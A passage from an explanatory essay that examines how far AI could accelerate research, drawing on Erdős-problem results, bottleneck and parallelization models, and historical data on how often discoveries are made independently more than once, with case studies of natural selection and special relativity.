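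Mathematics also has at least one real backlog of questions. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester began collecting them on a website in 2023. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones in August 2026. Bloom had hoped that modern methods would solve the obscure problems and leave the interesting, difficult ones.

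AI systems have begun to resolve some of these problems. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had used AI to examine 700 problems listed as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May, another DeepMind team reported that an AI system had solved 9 of 353 problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

The remaining problems may be much harder. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, and he and Adamczewski gave them to five AI systems in *FrontierMath Erdős*. With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent of them and the other four solved none. A constant capacity of 50 answers a year is therefore unrealistic. Researchers would probably solve the easy problems quickly and then slow down, unless their reasoning kept improving.

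AI may answer more open questions with larger budgets and better systems. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 unsolved mathematical problems and released 722 of the resulting papers in October 2026, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI publikuje 722 článků týkajících se nevyřešených matematických problémů*. The papers had not yet been peer reviewed. If most of them are correct, reasoning was the missing requirement for many open questions in mathematics. Fields that depend on experiments may have fewer such questions.

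### Jones on tasks that machines can't do

Outside mathematics, finding an answer usually takes more than reasoning. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) treats research as a set of tasks, such as defining a question, collecting data and writing up the results. He asks how much improvements in AI would speed up progress at a laboratory with a fixed budget. The answer depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how much a slow task holds back the others.

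A number called θ (theta) measures how much slow tasks matter. If r(j) is the output of task j, the pace of research is proportional to a kind of average of all the outputs, [∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ). This is the ordinary average when θ is 1 and the harmonic mean, in which low values count most, when θ is −1. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and one becomes infinitely productive, the ordinary average becomes infinite but the harmonic mean only doubles. Amdahl's law also uses a harmonic mean, so the model of arrival and solving times corresponds to a θ of −1.

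Jones gives the example of a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on machines and other non-human inputs, roughly the proportion in official statistics for rich countries. Suppose θ is −1 and the machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. Those tasks accounted for a third of the delay as well as a third of the budget. Eliminating that delay makes research 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also spend the freed money on the remaining tasks, which makes them 1.5 times as fast. Together, the two gains make research 2.25 times as fast.

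AI can achieve more by taking over tasks that people now do. The table shows the highest possible gains for the same laboratory if AI is infinitely productive at whatever it does.

| What AI does | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of the present machine tasks | 1.44 times |
| All of the present machine tasks | 2.25 times |
| All of these and a quarter of the human tasks | 4 times |
| All of these and half of the human tasks | 9 times |
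| All of these and nine tenths of the human tasks | 225 times |

To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of the tasks humans do, no matter how well it did them. If it took over four fifths of them, it would need to be only about ten times as productive as today's machines. In this model, the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them.

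*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a similar limit for research that people and AI do together. Even with unlimited computing power, AI can raise research capacity only up to a ceiling, which depends on the share of tasks that only people can do. If bottlenecks are as strong as in Jones's example, AI that can do half the tasks makes a group of researchers at most four times as productive as they would be without it.

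These limits would be much less severe if θ were closer to 1. Jones's main evidence for a θ of −1 is a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which compared teams in hundreds of scientific and technological fields to see how a team's results depend on its members. The estimates of θ were below zero in every field and about −1 in the typical field. But the study compared people with other people, and a weak team member may hold back a team in a different way from a slow machine, so the figure may not apply to AI.

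Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics doesn't progress millions of times faster than it used to. This is good evidence that improving one task has limited effects, but it doesn't show what would happen if AI improved most tasks at once. Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the tasks are mental, and much smaller ones in particle physics and drug development.

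The model can be used to check Amodei's forecast that AI could make biology progress ten times as fast. If θ is −1 and the laboratory's budget is typical, the forecast holds only if AI does more than half of the tasks that biologists now do. Amodei might accept this, since he imagines AI systems that design experiments and operate equipment. The disagreement would then be about which tasks still need a person in the laboratory.

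Jones's limits on how much research can speed up may be too high, because he assumes that a laboratory can speed up any human task by spending more on it. More money can't make a two-year study of patients finish in a month. The limits may also be too low, because he treats the list of tasks as fixed, and a substitute such as Amodei's cells in a dish would remove a slow task from that list.

### Limits on working in parallel

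Even if AI could do every research task, adding more AI researchers might not speed up progress proportionally. Phil Trammell explains why in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), written for the research group Epoch AI. A factory that doubles its workers and machines can make twice as many robots, but if two research teams write the same paper, the second adds almost nothing.

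The formula for multiples shows how quickly such duplication could grow. Suppose solving a problem takes two years and publishing the answer takes one. An average of 0.5 other researchers or teams will then find the answer before the first one publishes. With ten times as many researchers, the solving time falls to about ten weeks, but if publication still takes a year, an average of five others will find the answer in that time. To keep duplication at its old level, researchers would have to share results ten times as quickly. AI systems might be able to do this, since they don't need to wait for a journal.

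Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for the methods and tools that let many researchers do useful work at the same time, such as software that coordinates teams of AI systems. In his model, the scarcer of research effort and parallelization technology limits progress. He gives the example of a project to raise a robot factory's productivity. Today's engineers couldn't double it in ten minutes, however many of them joined, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably several times over.

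Trammell sees two limits in AI research. First, some experiments consist of steps that must be done in order. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one. Second, researchers have to divide up the work, learn from each other's results and put the pieces together. AI systems may do this much better than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time gain from this.

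Most models of AI that improves itself, including Forethought's, leave this limit out. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual forecasts still hold.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

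Nobody knows which case is correct. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than any difficulty in using them. The past is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with far more researchers. He proposes giving ever larger groups of AI systems the same research problem and measuring when adding more stops helping.

An early test suggests that organisation matters, though it doesn't show where the limit is. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) describes AI researchers that try to make small programs run faster on graphics chips, among other tasks. In seven comparisons, systems that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced programs that took 1.9 to 27.5 per cent less time to run than those from systems working independently. Specialised roles also improved on sharing alone in every comparison, by 1.3 to 33.9 per cent.

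Giving systems specialised roles may help, because systems that only share information can still have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, since the hundred would have had the same biases. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on computer chip research, likewise warns that separate research efforts may rediscover the same innovations. It advises researchers to work out which tools will soon exist anyway and to spend their time on harder, longer-term problems.

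Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, concludes that supporting more approaches is more worthwhile when the benefits are larger and when any single approach is less likely to succeed. If each approach has a 50 per cent chance, trying ten independent ones makes success almost certain, but this only doubles the chance of success from trying one. If each has a 5 per cent chance, trying ten raises the chance of success to 40 per cent, eight times as much. A large supply of AI researchers would therefore be most useful on hard questions that allow many different approaches, and least useful on questions that people are already about to answer.

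### Solving problems and conceiving new ones

All these models count answers, but an answer that replaces an old theory can be worth more than many that add detail to it. Li, Lin and Wu (2024) argue in *AI speeds up science, but scientists should guide its direction* that AI will produce few such breakthroughs as long as scientists organise their work around solving given problems.

Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of innovation. In recombination, researchers combine existing ideas that complement each other, as GPS did with satellites and radio navigation. In displacement, a new idea does the job of an old one and makes it obsolete, as Einstein's relativity did with Newton's account of motion. They believe that recombination is the usual way to solve a practical problem, while displacement comes from scientists competing to find the best theory.

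Li and colleagues measured displacement by checking whether later papers that cite a given paper also cite the works it built on. If most don't, the paper has probably displaced those works. Among 41 million articles, the share that displaced earlier work by this measure fell from 50 per cent in 1965 to 20 per cent in 2020. The share that combined sources in unusual ways, a sign of recombination, rose from 35 to 55 per cent. They attribute the change largely to the growth of big teams, which divide up a known problem among specialists. They also expect AI to reinforce this trend, because AI lets researchers remember and combine more, whereas a new theory often comes from ignoring much of what one knows.

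This warning is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The study measured how science changed before most researchers used AI, so it didn't measure AI's effect. A fall in the share of articles that displaced earlier work also needn't mean fewer breakthroughs, because the number of such articles still rose if the number of articles published each year grew more than two and a half times. The idea that good theories require forgetting is only a hypothesis about how people think, and it may not apply to machines.

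Recent work in mathematics fits part of the argument. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, examined nearly 33,000 mathematics papers posted online between March and August 2026. Authors disclosed AI help with constructing a proof in 1,225 of these papers, but with formulating a problem in only 146. The difference could mean that AI is worse at formulating problems, or that mathematicians prefer to do this themselves. They may also be less likely to disclose AI help when it was with formulating a problem.

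Many AI researchers, both optimists and sceptics, also expect ideas to be harder for AI than execution, according to the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Two participants thought that AI could easily produce many ideas, and that the hard part would be recognising the good ones. If they are right, AI could produce plenty of new questions while researchers still waited for someone to decide which to pursue.

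If AI is good at solving problems but poor at conceiving them, it shortens solving times and leaves arrival times mostly as they are. Fields with long lists of open problems would then gain much more than fields that lack good questions. But the two skills are hard to separate. Physics World notes that posing mathematical problems takes a broader range of skills than solving them. It also notes that a solution may require new mathematical tools, many of which Andrew Wiles had to develop to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. A machine that only solved the problems people gave it might still invent tools that let mathematicians ask new questions.

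## How often discoveries are made independently more than once

Frequent multiples suggest short solving times, so their frequency matters. Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 multiples, and Merton collected 264. Dean Simonton found 1,434 in a decade of searching by hand, according to Li and colleagues. These lists leave out discoveries that only one person made, so they don't show what share of discoveries were multiples. Merton's 264 would be nearly one in ten if scientists made 3,000 comparable discoveries in the period his list covers, but fewer than one in a thousand if they made 300,000.

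People who know many examples of independent discovery can easily overlook how many discoveries there are in total. The graph theorist Frank Harary, whom Whitty quotes, thought independent discovery was "probably more the rule than the exception" in a field growing as fast as his. He recalled a dozen or so cases, but graph theorists have proved a great many theorems.

The count also depends on how strictly one defines "independent". *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) surveys fields that developed similar mathematics for systems close to a sudden change, such as power grids at risk of cascading failure. Six of these fields made the discovery independently under a strict definition, and twelve under a loose one. The neuroscientists, for instance, had cited a physicist who worked on the same ideas, so a strict definition may exclude them.

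When discoveries are described more loosely, more of them count as multiples, as with the telephone. Looser descriptions also raise the rate of multiples by reducing the total number of discoveries. If a field produces 100 narrow results, no two alike, someone who sorts them into 50 broad discoveries of two results each will conclude that every discovery was a multiple.

### Price's apples

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price asked how many multiple discoveries chance alone would produce. He imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each grasp one at random. The apples stand for discoveries and the pickers for scientists. Some pickers get an apple to themselves, while others grasp the same one as somebody else.

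If the pickers choose independently and every apple is equally easy to reach, the number of hands on an apple follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of μ (mu) hands per apple, the share of apples with exactly k hands is e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!. Price assumed as many pickers as apples, so μ is 1. About 37 per cent of the apples then have no hands, 37 per cent have one, 18 per cent have two and 6 per cent have three. These shares resemble the pattern in Merton's list.

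| Discoverers | Apples expected, out of 1,000 | Cases in Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| One | 368 | Not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | Fewer than 1 | 11 |

Price's curve matches Merton's list well for two, three and four discoverers but poorly for the largest groups. The comparison also leaves out discoveries made only once, which are missing from Merton's list but needed to calculate a rate. The curve implies that 42 per cent of the discoveries people made were multiples, but nobody had counted, and the figure follows from Price's choice of equal numbers of apples and pickers.

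Simonton found that a Poisson distribution with an average of about 0.8 discoverers per discovery fitted a list of 579 multiples well. At that average, about 35 per cent of all completed discoveries would be multiples. He argued from such fits that chance explains multiples better than either genius or the spirit of the age.

The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected in 1983 that explanations other than chance could fit the data too. Price's pickers never learn that somebody has taken an apple, but scientists read about each other's results and stop looking. Brannigan and Wanner proposed a model in which each discovery makes a repetition less likely, and argued that it explains the lists at least as well as chance does. If they are right, Simonton's estimated average depends on both how many people are looking and how fast news travels, and news travelled much faster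 in 1950 than in 1600.

We could learn little about culture from even a perfect Poisson fit. Price's model starts with ripe apples and with pickers already under the tree, and doesn't explain how they came to be there. Whether a shared concern drew the pickers or a new instrument put the apples within reach, the counts follow the same curve, provided that the pickers then choose independently. A good fit would show only that discoverers behaved as if they were independent, and that discoveries did not differ much in how many people were likely to make them.

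We would expect an excess of large groups, like the one in Merton's list, if a shared concern drew many researchers to a few questions. If 900 of the apples attract half a picker each on average and the other 100 attract 5.5 each, there are still 1,000 pickers, but about 47 apples now have six or more. This doesn't establish a cultural influence, because the 100 popular apples might hang lower than the rest, in which case the accumulation explanation would account for the large groups equally well.

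### Rival papers in the citation record

*Is Science Inevitable?* replaces hand-made lists with citation data on more than 40 million journal articles. Li and colleagues use the disruption index, the measure behind their finding that a shrinking share of articles displaces earlier work. It sorts later papers into three groups. Some cite the paper in question but none of its references (Nᵢ), some cite both (Nⱼ), and some cite only the references (Nₖ). The index is

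D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ).

The score ranges from −1 to 1. Li and colleagues point out that a paper's most-cited reference typically receives about 40 per cent of the citations its references get. They therefore treat that reference as the paper's main competitor, and a high score as a sign that the paper has displaced it. If several papers displace the same reference, they count those papers as a multiple.

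Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and grouped those with the same most-cited reference. The group sizes had the same long tail as in the other three collections they tested, which contradicts Merton's Poisson model. They still think Merton was right to call discoveries inevitable.

The conclusion depends on whether papers that displace the same reference really make the same discovery. To support this, Li and colleagues report that high-scoring papers share a field with their most-cited reference 62 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent when fields are chosen at random. But researchers mostly cite work in their own field, so the random rate is easy to beat. The fields are also as broad as "Molecular Biology". The most important problem is that the test compares a paper with its reference rather than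 with the other paper that supposedly made the same discovery.

The method as described also sets no limit on the time between rivals. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a 1998 paper by Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz on "small-world" networks displaced a 1967 paper by Stanley Milgram. If a 1975 paper had also displaced Milgram's, it would count as a rival of the 1998 paper, despite the 23-year gap.

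Individual cases give mixed results. Li and colleagues pair Alan Turing with Alonzo Church, and the two did make the same discovery. Each proved that no general procedure can decide which statements of formal logic are valid, and Turing did his work before he learned of Church's.

The case of DNA is much weaker because the rival teams working on its structure were not independent. According to Li and colleagues, Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the double helix in 1953 independently of James Watson and Francis Crick. But before Watson and Crick finished their model, Watson had seen an X-ray photograph that Gosling took under Franklin's supervision, and Crick had read a report containing her measurements, so a decisive part of their evidence came from her. Franklin had worked out much of the structure herself, but her paper lacked the base pairing that suggests how DNA copies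 itself, and she and Gosling adjusted the paper after they learned of the model.

The method also misses some real multiples. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn show that a paper's score can fall sharply if it cites a rival. Two teams, led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting, announced the same new particle on 11 November 1974. Their papers, published in the same journal issue, cite each other and score −0.11 and −0.64. Without those two citations, they would score 0.085 and 0.80. The 1964 papers that explained why particles have mass, one by Peter Higgs and one by François Englert and Robert Brout, also score below the threshold of 0.2, as does the average Nobel Prize-winning paper, at 0.1.

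Researchers disagree about how much of the score reflects citation habits. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) argues that one of the best-known findings from the index, that small teams disrupt science more than large ones, disappears after adjustment for differences in citation practices. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) reply in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the critics' alternative measure depends systematically on the length of a paper's reference list, while the index does not. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn found some support for the critics when they shuffled the citations among papers but kept each paper's number of citations and references the same. Nobel Prize-winning papers still tended to score highly. A high score may therefore be weaker evidence about a paper's rivals than Li and colleagues suppose.

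The full title of *Is Science Inevitable?* claims that breakthroughs are "multiple, not singular", but the study focuses on how many times each multiple discovery was made and does not report what share of breakthroughs were made more than once. Its data on recent papers contain 624 multiples. If these averaged three papers each, they would account for about 15 per cent of the 12,564 papers, and the rest would be singletons.

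### Races to solve protein structures

Measuring how often discoveries are made independently more than once requires a record of nearly all the discoveries in a field, including those by teams that came second. Structural biology has such a record. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by passing X-rays through protein crystals, and journals require them to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive keeps each structure secret until about the time the paper appears, typically two to six months after the deposit.

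Hill and Stein (2025) used these dates in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* to find teams that had finished the same work without seeing each other's results. They count a race when a second team deposits its structure before the archive releases the first team's. In 2013, for example, a team at the University of California, Irvine deposited the structure of an enzyme joined to a partner protein on 27 March, and a team at Leiden University deposited the same structure a week later. The archive released Irvine's version in June, while Leiden's paper was still under review, and the Leiden team found the arrangement of the two proteins "essentially identical" to its own.

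Of the 67,297 structures in the archive from 1999 to 2017, 3,279 (just under 5 per cent) were in such a race. Hill and Stein estimate a 2.9 per cent chance that a rival will scoop a given project at this late stage.

These figures depend on the definition of a race. In their online appendix, Hill and Stein count two proteins as the same if their amino-acid sequences are at least 50 per cent similar, and they don't count teams with an author in common as rivals. They set the threshold at 50 per cent partly to get a larger sample. A threshold of 100 per cent would exclude teams working on nearly identical proteins from different species.

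The rate also depends on the denominator. Many deposits concern proteins whose structure somebody had already solved, so no team could have been first with them. Dividing the 1,611 races by the number of structures gives 2.4 per cent, while dividing them by the archive's 30,153 groups of proteins that are at least 50 per cent similar gives about 5 per cent. The 5 per cent is approximate because some races concerned close relatives within a group that already had a known structure.

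Both figures probably underestimate how often several teams pursue the same protein. Hill and Stein left out races that ended less than two weeks apart and papers that a journal published as companions, which are the most nearly simultaneous cases. They also left out teams that had not finished. In a separate analysis, they found 1,778 structures by teams that had collected their data but not yet made a deposit when the winner's structure appeared, compared with 979 by teams that lost at the late stage. Including the unfinished projects would nearly triple the number of losers. Neither count includes teams that gave up after losing.

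The unfinished teams did some work that went beyond duplication. They spent 1.4 years longer on their projects than teams that lost at the late stage, and they more often added other proteins or studied how the protein works. Many used the winner's structure to help solve their own.

Merton treated scientists' fear of being beaten to a discovery as evidence that multiples are common. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine a very promising project and estimate the chance that somebody would scoop it between submission and publication. The average estimate was 27 per cent, while the actual rate for comparable projects was about 8 per cent. Only 9 per cent of those invited took part, and people who had lost a race may have been more willing to respond. Still, scientists' fear of being scooped appears to be a poor guide to how often it happens.

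Structural biology may also have more completed multiples than most fields because its researchers are secretive. Four fifths of the biologists in the survey said they rarely or never circulate results before publication. In fields where researchers share drafts, many would hear of a rival in time to change course, so the same amount of competition would produce fewer multiples.

### Rates in other fields

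Clancy gathers evidence from several other fields, including a survey that Hagstrom carried out in 1966 and published in 1974. It asked scientists about their current project as well as their whole career. Only 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already anticipated their current project. If the average project was half finished, the chance of being anticipated over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. This is compatible with Hagstrom's better-known finding that nearly two thirds of scientists had been anticipated at least once, because a scientist who completes 40 projects, each with a 2.5 per cent risk, has a 64 per cent chance of being anticipated at least once. Multiples can therefore be common in scientists' careers even if they are a small share of discoveries.

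Painter and colleagues (2020) looked for new technical terms in papers on evolutionary medicine. Between 2007 and 2011, authors introduced 3,488 terms that others later used, and 197 of these (5.6 per cent) were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks the true rate is nearer 2 or 3 per cent, because some of the papers had the same author. A shared term is weaker evidence than a shared protein structure, since two papers can borrow a word from another field and use it for different purposes.

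Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that later papers repeatedly cite side by side, which he takes as a sign that the two report the same discovery. He found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, an index of 29.3 million biomedical papers, or about one pair for every 2,700 papers. This is far too low as an estimate of the overall rate, because the method detects a pair only if both papers have several citations and the full text of the papers citing them is available. It also misses any discoverer whom later authors ignore. Bikard writes in INSEAD Knowledge that some pairs are more alike than others, and he lets users of his data choose how similar two papers must be.

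In a rare check on how often such automatic methods are right, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn searched 332,518 physics papers for pairs from the same year that later research used in similar ways. They found 36,743 candidate papers and read the 80 with more than 300 citations. Thirty-four were independent discoveries, 30 came from authors who had spread one discovery over several papers, and 16 were neither. If the same proportions held for all the candidates, nearly 5 per cent of the physics papers would be independent multiples. This estimate is little more than a guess, because highly cited papers are unlikely to be typical.

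Patents give much lower rates. Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied earlier. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office could open a proceeding called an interference to decide who had been first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares them with the 6.3 million successful applications from about the same period, which gives a rate of 0.02 per cent. He thinks even this is too high, because some disputes may have involved two different inventions. But the figure leaves out inventors who never applied because they saw that they were too late, and those whose applications failed without an interference.

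Some later reinventors appear in rejected patent applications. In a large sample of patents, examiners cited about 14 per cent within ten years as grounds for rejecting a later application as not new. Often the later applicant had only claimed too much and could narrow the claim. Clancy estimates that at most 57 per cent of such rejections ended the application, so at most 8 per cent of the patents had a later reinventor in that decade. He puts little weight on this figure, since some applicants may have copied the earlier patent and other inventors may have searched the records and given up before applying.

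### How long the next discoverer would take

Measured rates range from 0.02 per cent for patent interferences to about 5 per cent for protein structures, far below the 35 or 42 per cent that the Poisson curves imply. Part of the difference arises because the lists include discoveries made years apart, while the archive measures a gap of a few months. The formula linking multiples to solving time can correct for this. If a share p of discoveries has a second discoverer within d years, and the chance of another discovery stays constant over time, the average wait for another discoverer is −d / ln(1 − p) years.

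| What the study counted | Share with another discoverer | Time allowed | Average wait for another discoverer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of similar proteins | About 5% | 2 to 6 months | 3 to 9 years |
| All protein structures | 2.4% | 2 to 6 months | 7 to 21 years |
| Projects in Hagstrom's survey | About 2.5% | 1 to 2 years (assumed) | 40 to 80 years |
| US patents with a later reinventor | At most 8% | 10 years | At least 120 years |

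Even where rates of independent discovery are highest, the wait for a second discovery is long. Clancy reaches a similar conclusion by a slightly different calculation. If the first discoverer drops an idea, and somebody else has a 2 or 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that it is still unpublished after twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent.

Periods when scientists could not communicate allow a rough test of how often they make the same discoveries independently. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) found that the titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent twenty years asking American colleagues about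 a problem that had stumped him. When he could finally ask a Soviet mathematician, he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

If discoveries were usually made independently more than once, scientific communities cut off from each other should have kept making the same ones. The wartime evidence is not decisive, because the two sides may have needed different things from their scientists, and titles show topics but not results. Borjas and Doran (2012) found no clear sign that the arrival of Soviet mathematics in the United States transformed American work. Perhaps the most important Soviet results had already reached the United States, or Americans had found them independently.

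Important discoveries seem to have more rivals. Protein structures that were in a race received 26 citations in five years, while the others received 17. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) also estimated how important each structure looked before anyone had solved it. The more promising structures attracted more competition, and teams finished them faster but less carefully. Clancy suggests that an important idea might have a 10 per cent chance of a rival each year. The average wait would then be about nine and a half years, and there would be a 12 per cent chance that nobody would make the discovery within twenty.

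However, the wait for another team to make the same discovery can be longer than the time needed to make it. A team typically deposits a protein structure one to two years after collecting its X-ray data. If another team would have taken ten years to solve the same protein, it would probably have spent most of that time on other proteins. So the low rate of multiples in this field reflects how few teams choose each question more than how hard the questions are.

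More teams could therefore have solved many structures sooner without much duplication. But they would also have needed crystals, X-ray facilities and money, so the rates do not show that extra reasoning alone would have helped. Clancy thinks the discoveries most at risk of a long delay are those whose importance nobody can see in advance. Few people work on them, and if one researcher gives up, decades may pass before anyone else tries.

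## Whether the question, the knowledge or the ability arrived last

To find out what had been missing before a particular discovery, one has to ask what changed shortly before somebody made it, because the rate of multiples doesn't show this. Each of the three explanations implies a different history.

| Explanation | What had long been available | What changed shortly before the discovery |
|---|---|---|
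| Cultural-lag | The knowledge and equipment | People began to ask the question, or to ask it in a form they could answer |
| Accumulation | The question | Researchers obtained a missing fact or instrument |
| Ability | The question and the knowledge, which able people had without finding the answer | An exceptional person took up the problem |

### Natural selection

In 1859, Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, 172 years after Newton's *Principia*, though his theory seems much easier than Newton's. Individuals of a species vary, and parents produce more offspring than can survive. Those with useful variations leave more descendants, so the species gradually changes. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asked the physicist Michael Nielsen why nobody had worked this out earlier. Nielsen thought animal breeders must have known large parts of the idea for a long time,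 since they improve their animals by choosing which ones to mate.

Other parts of the necessary knowledge were new. In the early 1830s the geologist Charles Lyell argued that the Earth was immensely old. Nielsen thinks this was crucial, because if the Earth were only 6,000 years old, species would have had to change so fast that people would have seen it happen. Patel also pointed to fossils, and to the long voyages that taught naturalists how species are distributed around the world. He checked an apparent forerunner, the Roman poet Lucretius, and found that he had imagined unfit species dying out once, early on, but not species continuing to change.

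Darwin's recollections fit the accumulation explanation up to a point. In *My Several Publications*, a part of his autobiography, he wrote that the voyage of the *Beagle* made him suspect that species change. He had found fossils of giant armoured animals that resembled living armadillos, and species that differed slightly from island to island in the Galápagos. He opened his first notebook on the subject in July 1837 and soon saw that breeders succeed by selection, but not how selection could work in nature. In October 1838 he read Malthus for amusement and realized that selection could work through the struggle for existence. That was about five years after Lyell finished his *Principles of Geology* and two years after the *Beagle* came home.

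Wallace did not have the same idea until February 1858. The two men's papers were read together that July, and newspapers later described the discovery as simultaneous. Wallace (1909), in *Acceptance Speech on Receiving the Darwin-Wallace Medal*, corrected them, saying that Darwin had been nearly twenty years ahead and that it would have been fair to divide the credit twenty years to one week. New knowledge can explain why nobody found the theory in 1738, but not why it took another nineteen years after Darwin for someone else to find it, since Lyell's and Malthus's books were on sale the whole time.

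Wallace asked why "so many of the greatest intellects" had failed to discover natural selection when he and Darwin succeeded, and he didn't think the answer was superior intelligence. Both men had been keen beetle collectors, which taught them to notice tiny differences between similar species. Both then travelled as collectors in regions rich in species, where the distribution of animals puzzled them and solitude gave them time to think. Both also remembered or read Malthus at the right moment. Herbert Spencer, Thomas Huxley and Lyell had great ability but lacked the collector's turn of mind and were occupied with other research. Three earlier writers, Wells, Matthew and Prichard, had stated the principle, but according to Wallace they lacked the facts about species, or enough interest in the problem, to see what the principle could explain.

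Wallace was speaking modestly at a celebration fifty years after the event. But if he was roughly right, the scarce thing was a particular combination of experience and interest in one person, which doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table. The pieces were public, but very few people had all of them. Extra reasoning might have helped here. Someone who combined Lyell, Malthus and the breeders' methods in 1833 could have had the theory five years before Darwin and twenty-five years before he or Wallace published it, though with less evidence.

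It is harder to say whether the question was new. Wallace described a race in which all philosophical biologists had taken part for half a century. Darwin denied that the subject had been "in the air", because he had sounded out many naturalists and never met one who seemed to doubt that species were permanent. Both may be right if people were discussing the question more freely outside professional natural history. In 1844 Robert Chambers anonymously published *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, a popular book which argued that species had developed by natural law. The Wallace Fund's *Wallace quotes* (2013) reproduces extracts in which Wallace says he accepted this view and, in a letter of 1847, plans to study one family of animals "with a view to the theory of the origin of species", soon before he left for the tropics. Wallace's history is therefore close to what the cultural-lag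 explanation describes, since a popular book gave him a question that he answered eleven years after the letter. Darwin got the question from fossils and island animals.

Malthus's essay was also part of the wider culture, but by their own accounts Darwin and Wallace did not take their question from it. They already wanted to know how species arise, and Malthus supplied a missing part of the answer. Brooke suggests in the London Review of Books that it may not be a coincidence that both men came from a country full of industrial competition. That competition may have made it easier to imagine a struggle for existence in nature, but Spencer and Huxley lived in the same country and did not come up with the theory.

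For years after 1838, even Darwin didn't notice a problem he later found obvious, which was that his theory had to explain why the descendants of one species grow more and more unlike each other. The solution came to him in his carriage, long after he had moved to the village of Down. Varied descendants can live in more kinds of places, so variety is an advantage. By his account, he needed only to notice the problem and not to learn any new fact, which supports the view that framing questions is partly a matter of reasoning.

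Having the idea was a small part of the work, however. The papers of 1858 attracted very little attention, and a professor in Dublin declared that everything new in them was false and everything true was old. Nielsen thinks Darwin's real achievement was to show how much of biology the idea explains. Wallace thought out his version in a few hours, so faster thinking would have saved him little time, and it could not have replaced Darwin's experiments. Darwin spent two decades experimenting and gathering evidence, with long interruptions for illness and the study of barnacles, and he might have gone on longer. According to Beccaloni, who has written on Wallace, Lyell read a paper of Wallace's in 1855, and after Darwin told him the theory in April 1856, Lyell urged Darwin to publish before someone else did.

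### Special relativity

The ability explanation fits special relativity better, because two of the best physicists of the time had most of the theory and did not complete it. In the usual story, the knowledge arrived last. Physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the "wind" that the Earth should meet as it moves through the ether. They found none, and Einstein explained why in 1905.

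Nielsen told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the Michelson-Morley experiment did not decide Einstein's thinking. Einstein later said he wasn't sure he had known of it, though he probably had. Michelson himself believed in the ether until he died. Leading physicists accepted the result but thought it told them something about what the ether must be like.

One of them was Hendrik Lorentz, who worked out how to convert one observer's measurements of position (x) and time (t) into those of another observer moving past at speed v. In modern notation, with c for the speed of light, his equations are

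x′ = γ(x − vt) and t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

At 60 per cent of the speed of light, γ is 1.25, so a moving clock counts four seconds while the observer it passes counts five. Einstein's theory contains the same equations as Lorentz's, but Lorentz thought that motion through the ether physically squeezes objects, and he treated the altered time as a mathematical convenience.

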